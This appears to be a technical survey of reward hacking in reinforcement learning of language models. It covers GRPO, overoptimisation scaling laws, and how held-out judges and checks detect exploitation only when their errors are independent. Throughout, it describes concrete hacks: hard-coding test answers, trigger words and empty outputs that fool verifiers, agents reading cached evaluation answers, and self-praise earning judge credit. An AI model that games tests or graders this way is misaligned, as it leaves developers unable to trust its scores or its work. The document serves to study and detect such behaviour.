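# Detecting reward hacking with checks kept out of the training reward, and how far such checks stay independent

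## Why the training reward cannot reveal its own exploitation

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means raising that score without improving the work. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an old example in which a simulated boat sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of completing its race. He also reports that today's AI agents often hard-code solutions to the automated tests that check their work. Both behaviours raise the score, so a developer who watches only the score will miss them. The usual remedy is a held-out check, which is any measurement of the model's behaviour that does not enter the training score.

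The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training shifts those probabilities. The training reward is the number that training tries to increase, and the verifier is the program or model that assigns this reward to each output. For a maths problem, the verifier can be a short program. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, the policy writes its final answer in a fixed format and a program compares it with a reference answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the verifier runs the code against test cases.

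Medical advice has no reference answer to match, so developers use a second language model, called a judge, to grade the output. The judge often works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and marks each criterion met or unmet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical formula, in which the reward is the combined weight of the desirable criteria that the answer meets and the undesirable ones that it avoids, divided by the total weight of all criteria. The reward therefore lies between 0 and 1.

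Developers care about true quality, meaning how well the output does the job, but they usually can't measure it directly. Papers therefore often call the training reward a proxy for it.

### One training step

Much current work uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in that paper and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. The verifier scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

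$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above its group's average and negative if it scored below. The update makes every token (word or word fragment) more likely in an above-average answer and less likely in a below-average one. Two further terms limit how far the policy moves in one step and how far it drifts from a reference model, but neither depends on whether an answer deserved its reward.

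For example, a policy might be asked to write a function that returns the number of days in a given month of a given year. The verifier consists of three tests that the policy can see: February 2024 (29 days), April 2023 (30) and February 1900 (28, since a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it). Suppose the policy writes eight programs. Two are correct. Five omit the century rule and fail the third test, although they would give the right answer for every month from 1901 to 2099. The eighth compares the input with the three test cases and returns the stored answer, without any calendar logic.

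Three programs get a reward of 1 and five get 0, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. The hard-coded program gets the same advantage as the two correct ones, and the update moves the policy away from the five that were nearly right.

The problem gets worse on harder tasks. If all eight programs fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each answer passes with probability $p$, all $G$ answers in a group get the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is 43% for $p = 0.1$ and a group of eight. If one of the eight programs hard-codes the tests while seven honest attempts fail, the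 mean is 0.125 and the hack gets an advantage of +2.65, twice what it got in the easier group. The push towards a hack is therefore strongest on prompts where the policy cannot yet do the real task, because no honest attempt earns the reward there.

### One curve, several explanations

Let $Q$ be the share of the policy's programs that are truly correct, $a$ the share that are wrong but pass, and $m$ the share that are right but fail. The pass rate, which here is the average training reward, is

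$$R = Q + a - m$$

Suppose $R$ climbs from 40% to 80% over a training run, with $m$ at zero throughout. $Q$ may have doubled. It may also have stayed at 40%, with hard-coded programs making up the other 40 points, or fallen to 30% while $a$ rose to 50%. The developer sees the same curve in all three cases and cannot distinguish them from $R$ alone, because there is one equation and more than one unknown.

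A second measurement supplies another equation, $R' = Q + a' - m'$. Subtract it from the first and $Q$ drops out:

$$R - R' = (a - m) - (a' - m')$$

The gap between the two scores depends only on their errors. If the second score comes from running each program on dates that the policy never saw, the hard-coded programs fail, $R'$ follows $Q$, and the gap widens as hacking spreads. If the second score has the same errors as the first, the gap stays at zero however much hacking there is. The second score therefore needs different errors, and it is easy to pick one that has the same ones. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) tracks the reward on prompts kept out of training, scored by the same judge, and finds that it rises along with the training reward. This is decent evidence that the gains extend beyond the training prompts, but a habit that earns undeserved credit from a judge on old prompts will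 generally earn it on new ones too. The paper acknowledges that it has no cross-judge measurements yet.

Bansal and colleagues write that the score of the rubric they train on "is guaranteed to rise" and is "by itself uninformative" about whether the policy improved. "Guaranteed" is a little strong, since optimisation can stall. A flat reward curve is a sign that something is wrong, but a rising one doesn't show whether the policy improved.

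A sudden jump in the reward curve is sometimes a good reason to check whether the policy has found an exploit, but real progress also comes in jumps. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model improved sharply at around step 8,200 of its training because the developers had just doubled the maximum length of its answers. Developers can also read the outputs, and often should. A quick look at the calendar program would show that it is hard-coded. But reading is a second measurement, made by a person whose errors differ from the verifier's.

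A developer cannot be sure from the reward function alone that a rising reward curve is safe to trust. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. With such a proxy, a rising curve would at least rule out harm. The paper proves that when every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose at random among actions, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. An actual run visits only a few of these policies, so the theorem does not predict that any given run will go wrong.

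### Measuring the divergence

Early evidence that optimising a learned reward eventually makes outputs worse was mostly anecdotal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. They studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the OpenAI researchers used a large reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to score the same answers. They treated the gold score as the true reward and did not use it in the optimisation.

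They optimised in two ways, by best-of-$n$ sampling and by reinforcement learning. Best-of-$n$ sampling involves no training. The policy writes $n$ answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The reinforcement learning used PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that trains an additional model to estimate the baseline instead of using a group average. They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is how far the new policy has moved from the initial one. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the initial one, and average this over answers that the new policy writes. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 6, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

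With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and scores shifted so that the initial policy averages zero, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets the drag that builds up as optimisation continues. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it held. The reinforcement-learning formula has infinite slope at the origin, so it cannot be right for very small $d$.

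Both curves rise and then fall, peaking at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The true score falls back to that of the initial policy at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, roughly linearly in $d$, so it doesn't show where the true score starts to fall.

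These distances matter when defining hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reserves the term for policies whose true reward has dropped below that of the base policy, because the designer would then have done better not to optimise at all. On these curves, that definition excludes the entire decline from the peak to zero. Under the broader definition, which includes any gain in reward that does not come from quality, the decline counts as hacking while there is still a good checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) to return to.

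Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn in true quality mainly to optimisation pushing the policy towards answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, where the patterns that the proxy relies on no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy will favour length without limit, including lengths at which more words make an answer worse. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the downturn. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then selecting for a higher proxy score would keep raising true quality, but more slowly than the proxy score (half as fast if quality and noise have equal variances).

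Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped, so better reward models let a policy move further from its starting point before its gold score falls. But a 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion one, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence, the standard safeguard, worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

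One example from the paper shows the process on a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was a remark about tornadoes, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Single questions are noisy, but the gold model scored the potholes above the sponge, so it also makes mistakes, and the experiment treats its scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues list this among their limits, noting that their setting leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend, and that in practice the errors of different reward models may correlate substantially.

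The pattern has also appeared outside that laboratory setup. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced it with openly available models, and also with a quarter of the preference labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human raters. Taking the lowest score from five proxies removed the decline for best-of-$n$ and reduced it for reinforcement learning, but confirming this still required a separate gold model. DeepSeek encountered the same problem while developing R1. The reward from its helpfulness model trended upwards as performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, and the developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

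*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise, peak and fall when the reward comes from a language-model judge with a rubric, in runs scored with a second, stronger judge. The effect of size also seems to carry over. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds that within a model family, policies exploit the larger judge less deeply. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs against a weak judge, the training reward was at or near its highest at the final checkpoint, well after the score from a stronger panel of judges had peaked.

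## What makes a check independent enough

Keeping a score out of the training reward does not by itself make the score independent. Its errors may still match the reward's errors, and the policy may be able to get at it. Four conditions matter, and a check can meet some of them while failing others:

1. No path into training. The check's score does not influence the policy, whether through the gradient, through filtering of the training data or through selection among checkpoints.
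2. Uncorrelated errors. Among outputs of equal true quality, the check is no more likely to overrate the ones that the reward overrates.
3. Uncorrelated errors on unusual outputs. The same holds for the strange outputs that training produces, as well as for the ordinary ones that the policy wrote at the start.
4. No access. The policy can neither read the check nor alter it.

A check can influence training in ways that are easy to overlook. A developer might discard every answer that fails the check and fine-tune the policy on the rest. The check isn't part of the reward, but the policy still learns to write answers that pass it, including some that shouldn't pass. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest check score has a similar but weaker effect. Even a good score can become unreliable once it is used in training. *Correlated Proxies* used a large reward model as the true reward in its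 chatbot experiments, as Gao and colleagues had done, and found that a policy could hack this model too, given enough optimisation.

The held-out score that Mahmoud and colleagues use meets only some of the conditions. It comes from a panel of three frontier models from different families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), and an answer gets credit for a criterion only if all three agree. The panel's verdicts do not enter the reward, and a policy that only writes answers has no obvious way to read or change them. But the panel grades the same prompts against the same rubrics as the training judge. If a medical rubric has no criterion about drug interactions, neither the panel nor the training judge will penalize an answer that leaves out a dangerous one. The researchers chose this design so that any gap between the two scores must come from the judges, but it also means the panel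 cannot reveal exploitation of the rubric itself.

A check whose errors are otherwise acceptable can still fail because of what the agent can access. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early benchmark runs without a sandbox, in which agents had file-reading tools and worked in directories that held cached outputs from earlier evaluations. An agent could therefore look up the answers, no matter how accurate the scoring was.

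### What correlated errors cost

A simple model shows how much of a false gain a check can reveal. Let $V$ be the true quality of an output, $P$ its training reward and $M$ its score on the check:

$$P = V + e_1 \qquad\qquad M = V + e_2$$

We scale $V$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the policy's outputs. The errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ have mean 0, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $r$. We assume that they are independent of $V$ and that all three variables are jointly normal.

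Now look only at outputs with a reward of $p$. Training pushes towards high values of $p$, and part of any high reward is luck or error. With normal variables, the expected value of $V$ at $P = p$ is $p$ times the covariance of $V$ and $P$, divided by the variance of $P$. The covariance is 1 and the variance is $1 + s_1^2$, so

$$E[V \mid P = p] = \frac{p}{1 + s_1^2}$$

Gao and colleagues use the same formula for the part of overoptimisation that comes from noise in the proxy. The check's covariance with $P$ is $1 + r s_1 s_2$, because the two scores have both the quality and some of the error in common. Its expected reading is therefore

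$$E[M \mid P = p] = \frac{p\,(1 + r s_1 s_2)}{1 + s_1^2}$$

The illusory gain is the part of the reward that is not quality, $p - E[V]$, which equals $p s_1^2/(1 + s_1^2)$. The developer cannot observe it. What the developer can observe is the gap between the two scores, $p - E[M]$, which equals $p(s_1^2 - r s_1 s_2)/(1 + s_1^2)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the illusory gain that the check exposes:

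$$1 - r\,\frac{s_2}{s_1}$$

With $s_1 = s_2 = 1$ and a reward of $p = 2$, true quality is 1, and half of the reward is illusory.

| Error correlation $r$ | Reward | True quality | Check reads | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 10% |

In the last row, the reward is 2.0 and the check is 1.9, so the developer would reasonably conclude that nearly all of the gain is real.

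A crude check whose errors are uncorrelated with the reward's can detect hacking better than an accurate check whose errors are correlated with them. When $r$ is zero, the share exposed is 100% however inaccurate the check is. Inaccuracy makes individual readings noisy, but the developer can reduce the noise by averaging over more outputs. With $s_2 = 2$ and $r = 0$, the mean of 400 readings has a standard error of about 0.11, which is small compared with the gap of 1 between reward and quality. Averaging does not remove correlated error, so a check whose errors are half as large as the reward's and have a correlation of 0.9 with them misses 45% of the illusory gain however many outputs it scores.

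The developer cannot find $r$ from how well the two scores agree. With $s_1 = s_2 = 1$ and $r = 0.9$, the scores correlate at 0.95 across ordinary outputs. Two much more accurate scorers, with error spreads of 0.23 and uncorrelated errors, would also correlate at 0.95. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs some outputs whose true quality is known, for example from careful expert grading.

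### Errors in the tails

The model's weakness is that it applies a single value of $r$ to all outputs. Suppose the reward and the check have independent ordinary errors with a spread of 1 point, but both overrate any answer containing a certain phrase by 5 points. At the start of training, one answer in a thousand contains the phrase. Measured across all answers at that stage, $r$ is about 0.02, so the formula predicts that the check will expose 98% of any illusory gain. If training then puts the phrase into every answer, both scores rise by 5 points and the check exposes none of the increase.

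The normal distributions also matter because they rule out the fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result depends on the tail of the error, or how often very large errors occur. If such errors are common enough, pushing the measure higher stops helping the true goal or even harms it.

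That work assumed that the error does not depend on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. In its normal case, expected quality keeps rising with the measure as long as quality varies more than the error does. The measure still becomes less informative, since its correlation with quality among the top-scoring outputs falls towards zero. The paper also constructs a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany low quality, and the expected quality of the top-scoring outputs falls to its minimum. Some real exploits look more like this second case. For example, an answer that gets full marks for a single bracket has no quality and the largest possible error.

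*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking in terms of a correlation that breaks down under optimisation. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. In one example, a traffic simulation has a few self-driving cars among human drivers, the true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving. The optimised policy made its cars block the highway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward, the negative of total commute time, was about 25 times worse than under the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so data from ordinary driving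 could not have shown that the correlation fails there.

The paper also proves a lower bound on the true improvement. With $\Delta V$ and $\Delta P$ for the changes in true and proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy,

$$\Delta V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta P - \sqrt{(1 - \rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far behaviour has moved from the base policy. It is the ratio of a behaviour's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over what the new policy does, minus one. Suppose $\rho = 0.8$. If the new policy's behaviour is on average twice as likely as it was under the base policy, $\chi^2$ is 1, and the theorem guarantees a true improvement only when the proxy rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations. If the behaviour is on average 101 times as likely, $\chi^2$ is 100 and the threshold is 6 standard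 deviations.

The proof does not assume that training used the score, so the bound also applies to a held-out check. If a developer validates a check on early outputs, the guarantee weakens as the policy's outputs diverge from those. The bound describes the worst case, and a given check may be much more reliable, but the early validation cannot establish that it will be.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

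A verifier's average error rate is a poor predictor of how its errors will affect training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by adding errors to a program that could perfectly verify answers to sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A random error depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, the verifier might accept each wrong answer with 50% probability. A systematic error depends on some feature of the prompt or the output, such as a particular word. It is exploitable if it gives undeserved reward for something the policy can learn to produce.

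After training, the two main policies got the following percentages of new sums right on a single attempt. Before training, at the same sampling settings, they got 20.6% and 16.2% right.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3, 1.7B | OLMo3, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
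| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Both trigger words earn full reward regardless of the answer, but "python" does far more damage than "Certainly". The policy mostly put "Certainly" in front of a normal solution. Soon almost every answer earned the reward, so the policy had nothing left to learn from and its accuracy levelled off. With "python", the policy learned to write code and then make up its output, so training reinforced a way of answering that gets sums wrong. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the trigger appears at the start of training and whether answers that contain it tend to be better or worse than average. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same flaw did it no harm. The policy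 also stopped relying on the flaw when the verifier accepted "python" answers only half of the time, presumably because a correct answer then earned more reward.

Random errors do less damage because the policy can't do anything to attract or avoid them. If the verifier accepts wrong answers at rate $f_+$ and rejects right ones at rate $f_-$, a right answer earns $1 - f_- - f_+$ more than a wrong one on average, whatever the policy writes. While that difference is positive, the training signal is weaker but usually still favours right answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) find the same broad pattern, with exceptions, in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. In one of those studies, a Qwen model scored 72% on a maths benchmark after the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without flips. A Llama model collapsed when they flipped 30%.

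A developer can correct a held-out check's pass rate if the check's errors are random, but not if they are systematic. With random errors, a check that passes a share $f_+$ of wrong answers and fails a share $f_-$ of right ones has a pass rate of $f_+ + (1 - f_+ - f_-)Q$, where $Q$ is the share of answers that are right. With $f_+$ at 20% and $f_-$ at 10%, a pass rate of 62% means that 60% of the answers are right, and this conversion works at every checkpoint. With systematic errors, $f_+$ and $f_-$ change as the policy changes. In the runs where the verifier accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50.

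A policy can exploit a judge's systematic error only if it first produces answers that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, define a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the starting policy produces it, times the probability that the judge wrongly accepts it. They studied 14 patterns of empty or evasive answers to maths problems, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Only 19 of 174,760 answers from their base policy fit any of these patterns, so they fine-tuned it to produce them more often. Policies then exploited at least one pattern in 12 of 36 main training runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In several runs the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often, which exposure did not predict.

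These measurements suggest choosing a held-out judge by testing it on the patterns with the highest exposure under the training judge. One verifier in the study accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%. The model it was fine-tuned from accepted them on 13% and 37%, and a third judge, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4%. On the policy's own answers, the six judges that Lyu and colleagues measured had balanced accuracies (the average of their accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 93% to 99%. Judges that perform similarly on normal answers could therefore give very different results once a policy has learned to answer with the bracket.

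### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. If each of two versions fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail on one in a million. The Airbus A310 used two separately developed programs to control its slats and flaps.

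Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs if failures were independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

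Four of the programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results in borderline cases when precision is limited. But *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of the programs, also caused failures on the same inputs. It adds that a NASA-led group reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs. This suggests that comparing lists of judges' known biases is not enough to establish independence, because two judges with different weaknesses can still fail on the same difficult answer.

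Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations that assume independence overstate the benefit of redundancy, not that redundancy is useless. A recent rerun supports both points. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the same specification and tested 48 of the resulting programs, written with various models and in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had made the same geometric error, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419, which is also the number of inputs on which several programs failed together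 within each language. Voting removed the individual mistakes but not the one that many programs shared, and a panel of judges has the same limitation.

Failures may also be more strongly correlated on unusual inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems and scored how far joint failures exceeded the number expected by chance. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Much of that increase comes from the larger number of edge-case tests, since the score grows with the square root of the number of tests and problems averaged about 21 edge-case tests and 10 ordinary ones. Converting the scores to plain correlations with those averages gives roughly 0.68 for ordinary tests and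 0.77 for edge cases.

In all these experiments, the test inputs did not depend on which programs failed. Reinforcement learning is a harder case, because it steers the policy towards whatever the reward overrates. If the check overrates the same things, its errors will become more common as training goes on.

Direct tests of independence have a limit too, because rare failures are hard to observe. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. An exploit can also be hard to find at the start of training. If it appears in one output in a thousand, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. But a successful exploit becomes more common during training, so a developer who repeats the comparison on outputs from later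 checkpoints, and has experts grade some of them, will have many more examples of the errors that matter.

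## Scoring the same outputs with a judge that training never uses

On open-ended tasks, the usual held-out check is a second language-model judge. A cheap model, the training judge, grades every answer the policy writes during training, and its grades form the reward. Every 20 or 25 training steps, the policy also answers a fixed set of prompts that are not in the training data. Both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade these answers, and the developer plots the two scores against training steps. If the answers improve, both scores should rise. If the training judge's score keeps rising after the held-out judge's has levelled off or fallen, the policy has probably learned to get higher scores from the training judge without improving its answers, although a biased judge can also produce a gap.

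The main reason to keep the stronger judge out of the reward is cost. GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the reward in Yang and colleagues' runs, costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6, their held-out judge, costs $3 and $15. The reward also requires far more grading than the check does. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 12,519 prompts on each of five passes through the data, so the training judge graded about a million answers. Testing 300 prompts every 25 steps produces about 6,000 answers over the whole run, so three held-out judges would do about 18,000 gradings, less than 2% of the training judge's total. A developer who could afford to put the stronger judge in the reward would probably get a better policy, but would then need another judge to check it.

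The training judge and the independent judge should grade the same answers. *Autorubric* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash for both the training reward and evaluation, and reported a gain of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.4-mini as an independent judge, the gain was 0.023. But GPT-5.4-mini graded newly sampled answers, so the effect of changing the judge can't be separated from the effect of changing the answers.

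The held-out judge also has to stay the same throughout, which the developer can't fully control. *QUBRIC* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluation judge for its main results, but that model is no longer available, and a later analysis in the paper uses Sonnet 4.6. A developer who has saved the answers from every checkpoint can regrade them all with the replacement judge.

When the correct answers are known, the developer can compute the second score without a judge and log it for every training answer. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained a policy on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. It also logged correctness, with zero weight in the update. The reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 while the correctness score stayed near zero. On separate test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because answers grew so long that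 they hit the length limit before giving the required yes or no. The logged score was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so it could hardly distinguish a policy that guesses from one that never answers. Logging the share of questions answered would have shown the problem directly.

### Two judges on medical and science prompts

Yang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on medical prompts and another on science prompts. Every 20 training steps, they tested the medical model on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They tested the science model on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The science training data draws on ResearchQA, so they report results only for the 368 test prompts that don't appear in training.

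They logged four quantities:

- the held-out judge's score, as the best available estimate of true quality
- the gap between the two judges' scores
- the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the held-out judge marks as unmet
- the reward on the training prompts, to check that a remedy for hacking had not merely slowed training down

On the medical prompts, the training judge's and held-out judge's scores both rose until about step 240, when the held-out score peaked at 31.2%. The held-out score then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science prompts, the held-out score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Over the last 200 steps, the average reward on the training prompts was 98% in the medical run and 95% in the science run, so both runs would have looked very successful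 to a developer watching only the reward.

The science result is much stronger than the medical one, since a 3-point fall in a single medical run could be partly chance. But the study's smaller models, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, also declined in both domains. Their averages over the last 200 steps were 4 to 5 points below their peaks on medical prompts and 16 to 22 points below on science. The answers also support the held-out judge's scores. Late in training, the 8-billion-parameter policy mostly wrote repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all its science answers ran to the length limit.

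In these tests, both judges apply the benchmark's rubrics instead of the training rubrics, so the gap between their scores comes from the judges alone. A fall in the held-out score can also come from faults in the training rubrics, such as rewarding headers.

Opposite errors cancel out in the gap but not in the overclaim fraction. At step 600 of the medical run, the training judge passed 87.7% of the criteria that earn points. The held-out judge rejected criteria worth 41.5 percentage points of that and accepted another 2.5 points that the training judge had failed, so its own pass rate was 48.7%. In all the runs that Yang and colleagues broke down this way, criteria that only the held-out judge passed made up at most 3.1% of the total. The training judge's errors were therefore almost entirely in the policy's favour. Some of this is ordinary leniency, since the medical gap was already 29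 points at its narrowest, before widening to 44 as training went on.

Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. An answer template that satisfies a generic criterion such as "well-organized" then gets no reward for it on the steps that leave that criterion out. Removing half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's late held-out scores by 2 points on medical prompts and 7 points on science. The peaks hardly changed, so these gains reflect a slower decline, but the science score still fell by 16 points.

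The gains also appeared in another group's tests. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) used dropout as a baseline, with a smaller Qwen model and a different training judge. Dropout raised late-training averages by 1.3 to 4.2 points on four benchmarks. The largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, which can be scored without relying on a judge's preferences. The paper's own method, which groups related criteria and gives each group equal weight in the update, gained 1.9 to 9.0 points.

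Nobody knows in advance which errors a real judge makes, so it is hard to say exactly when a policy starts to exploit them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known error by adding 0.5 to the normal judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. They logged the normal score separately. In six of eight settings the policy learned to earn the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478, and the normal score then stalled or fell. The medical policy that learned self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. This is good evidence that an exploitable judge can undo the benefit of training. It doesn't show that an outside judge would have detected the exploitation, because the normal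 score excluded the planted error by design.

### How much of the new credit is undeserved

To separate real improvement from exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the training judge has just started to mark as met. For each criterion on each test prompt, let $N_t$ be 1 if the training judge marks it as met at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Let $J_t$ be 1 if all three members of the held-out panel mark it as unmet at checkpoint $t$. With $w$ for the criterion's weight in the rubric,

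$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

where both sums run over all criteria on all test prompts. If the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion on which the panel splits does not count as exploited.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four runs, one with a weak training judge and one with a strong one in each of two domains, medicine and science. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that agreed on 92% in both domains.

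| Training judge | Medical exploitation rate | Science exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stays between 15% and 21% | stays between 19% and 28% |

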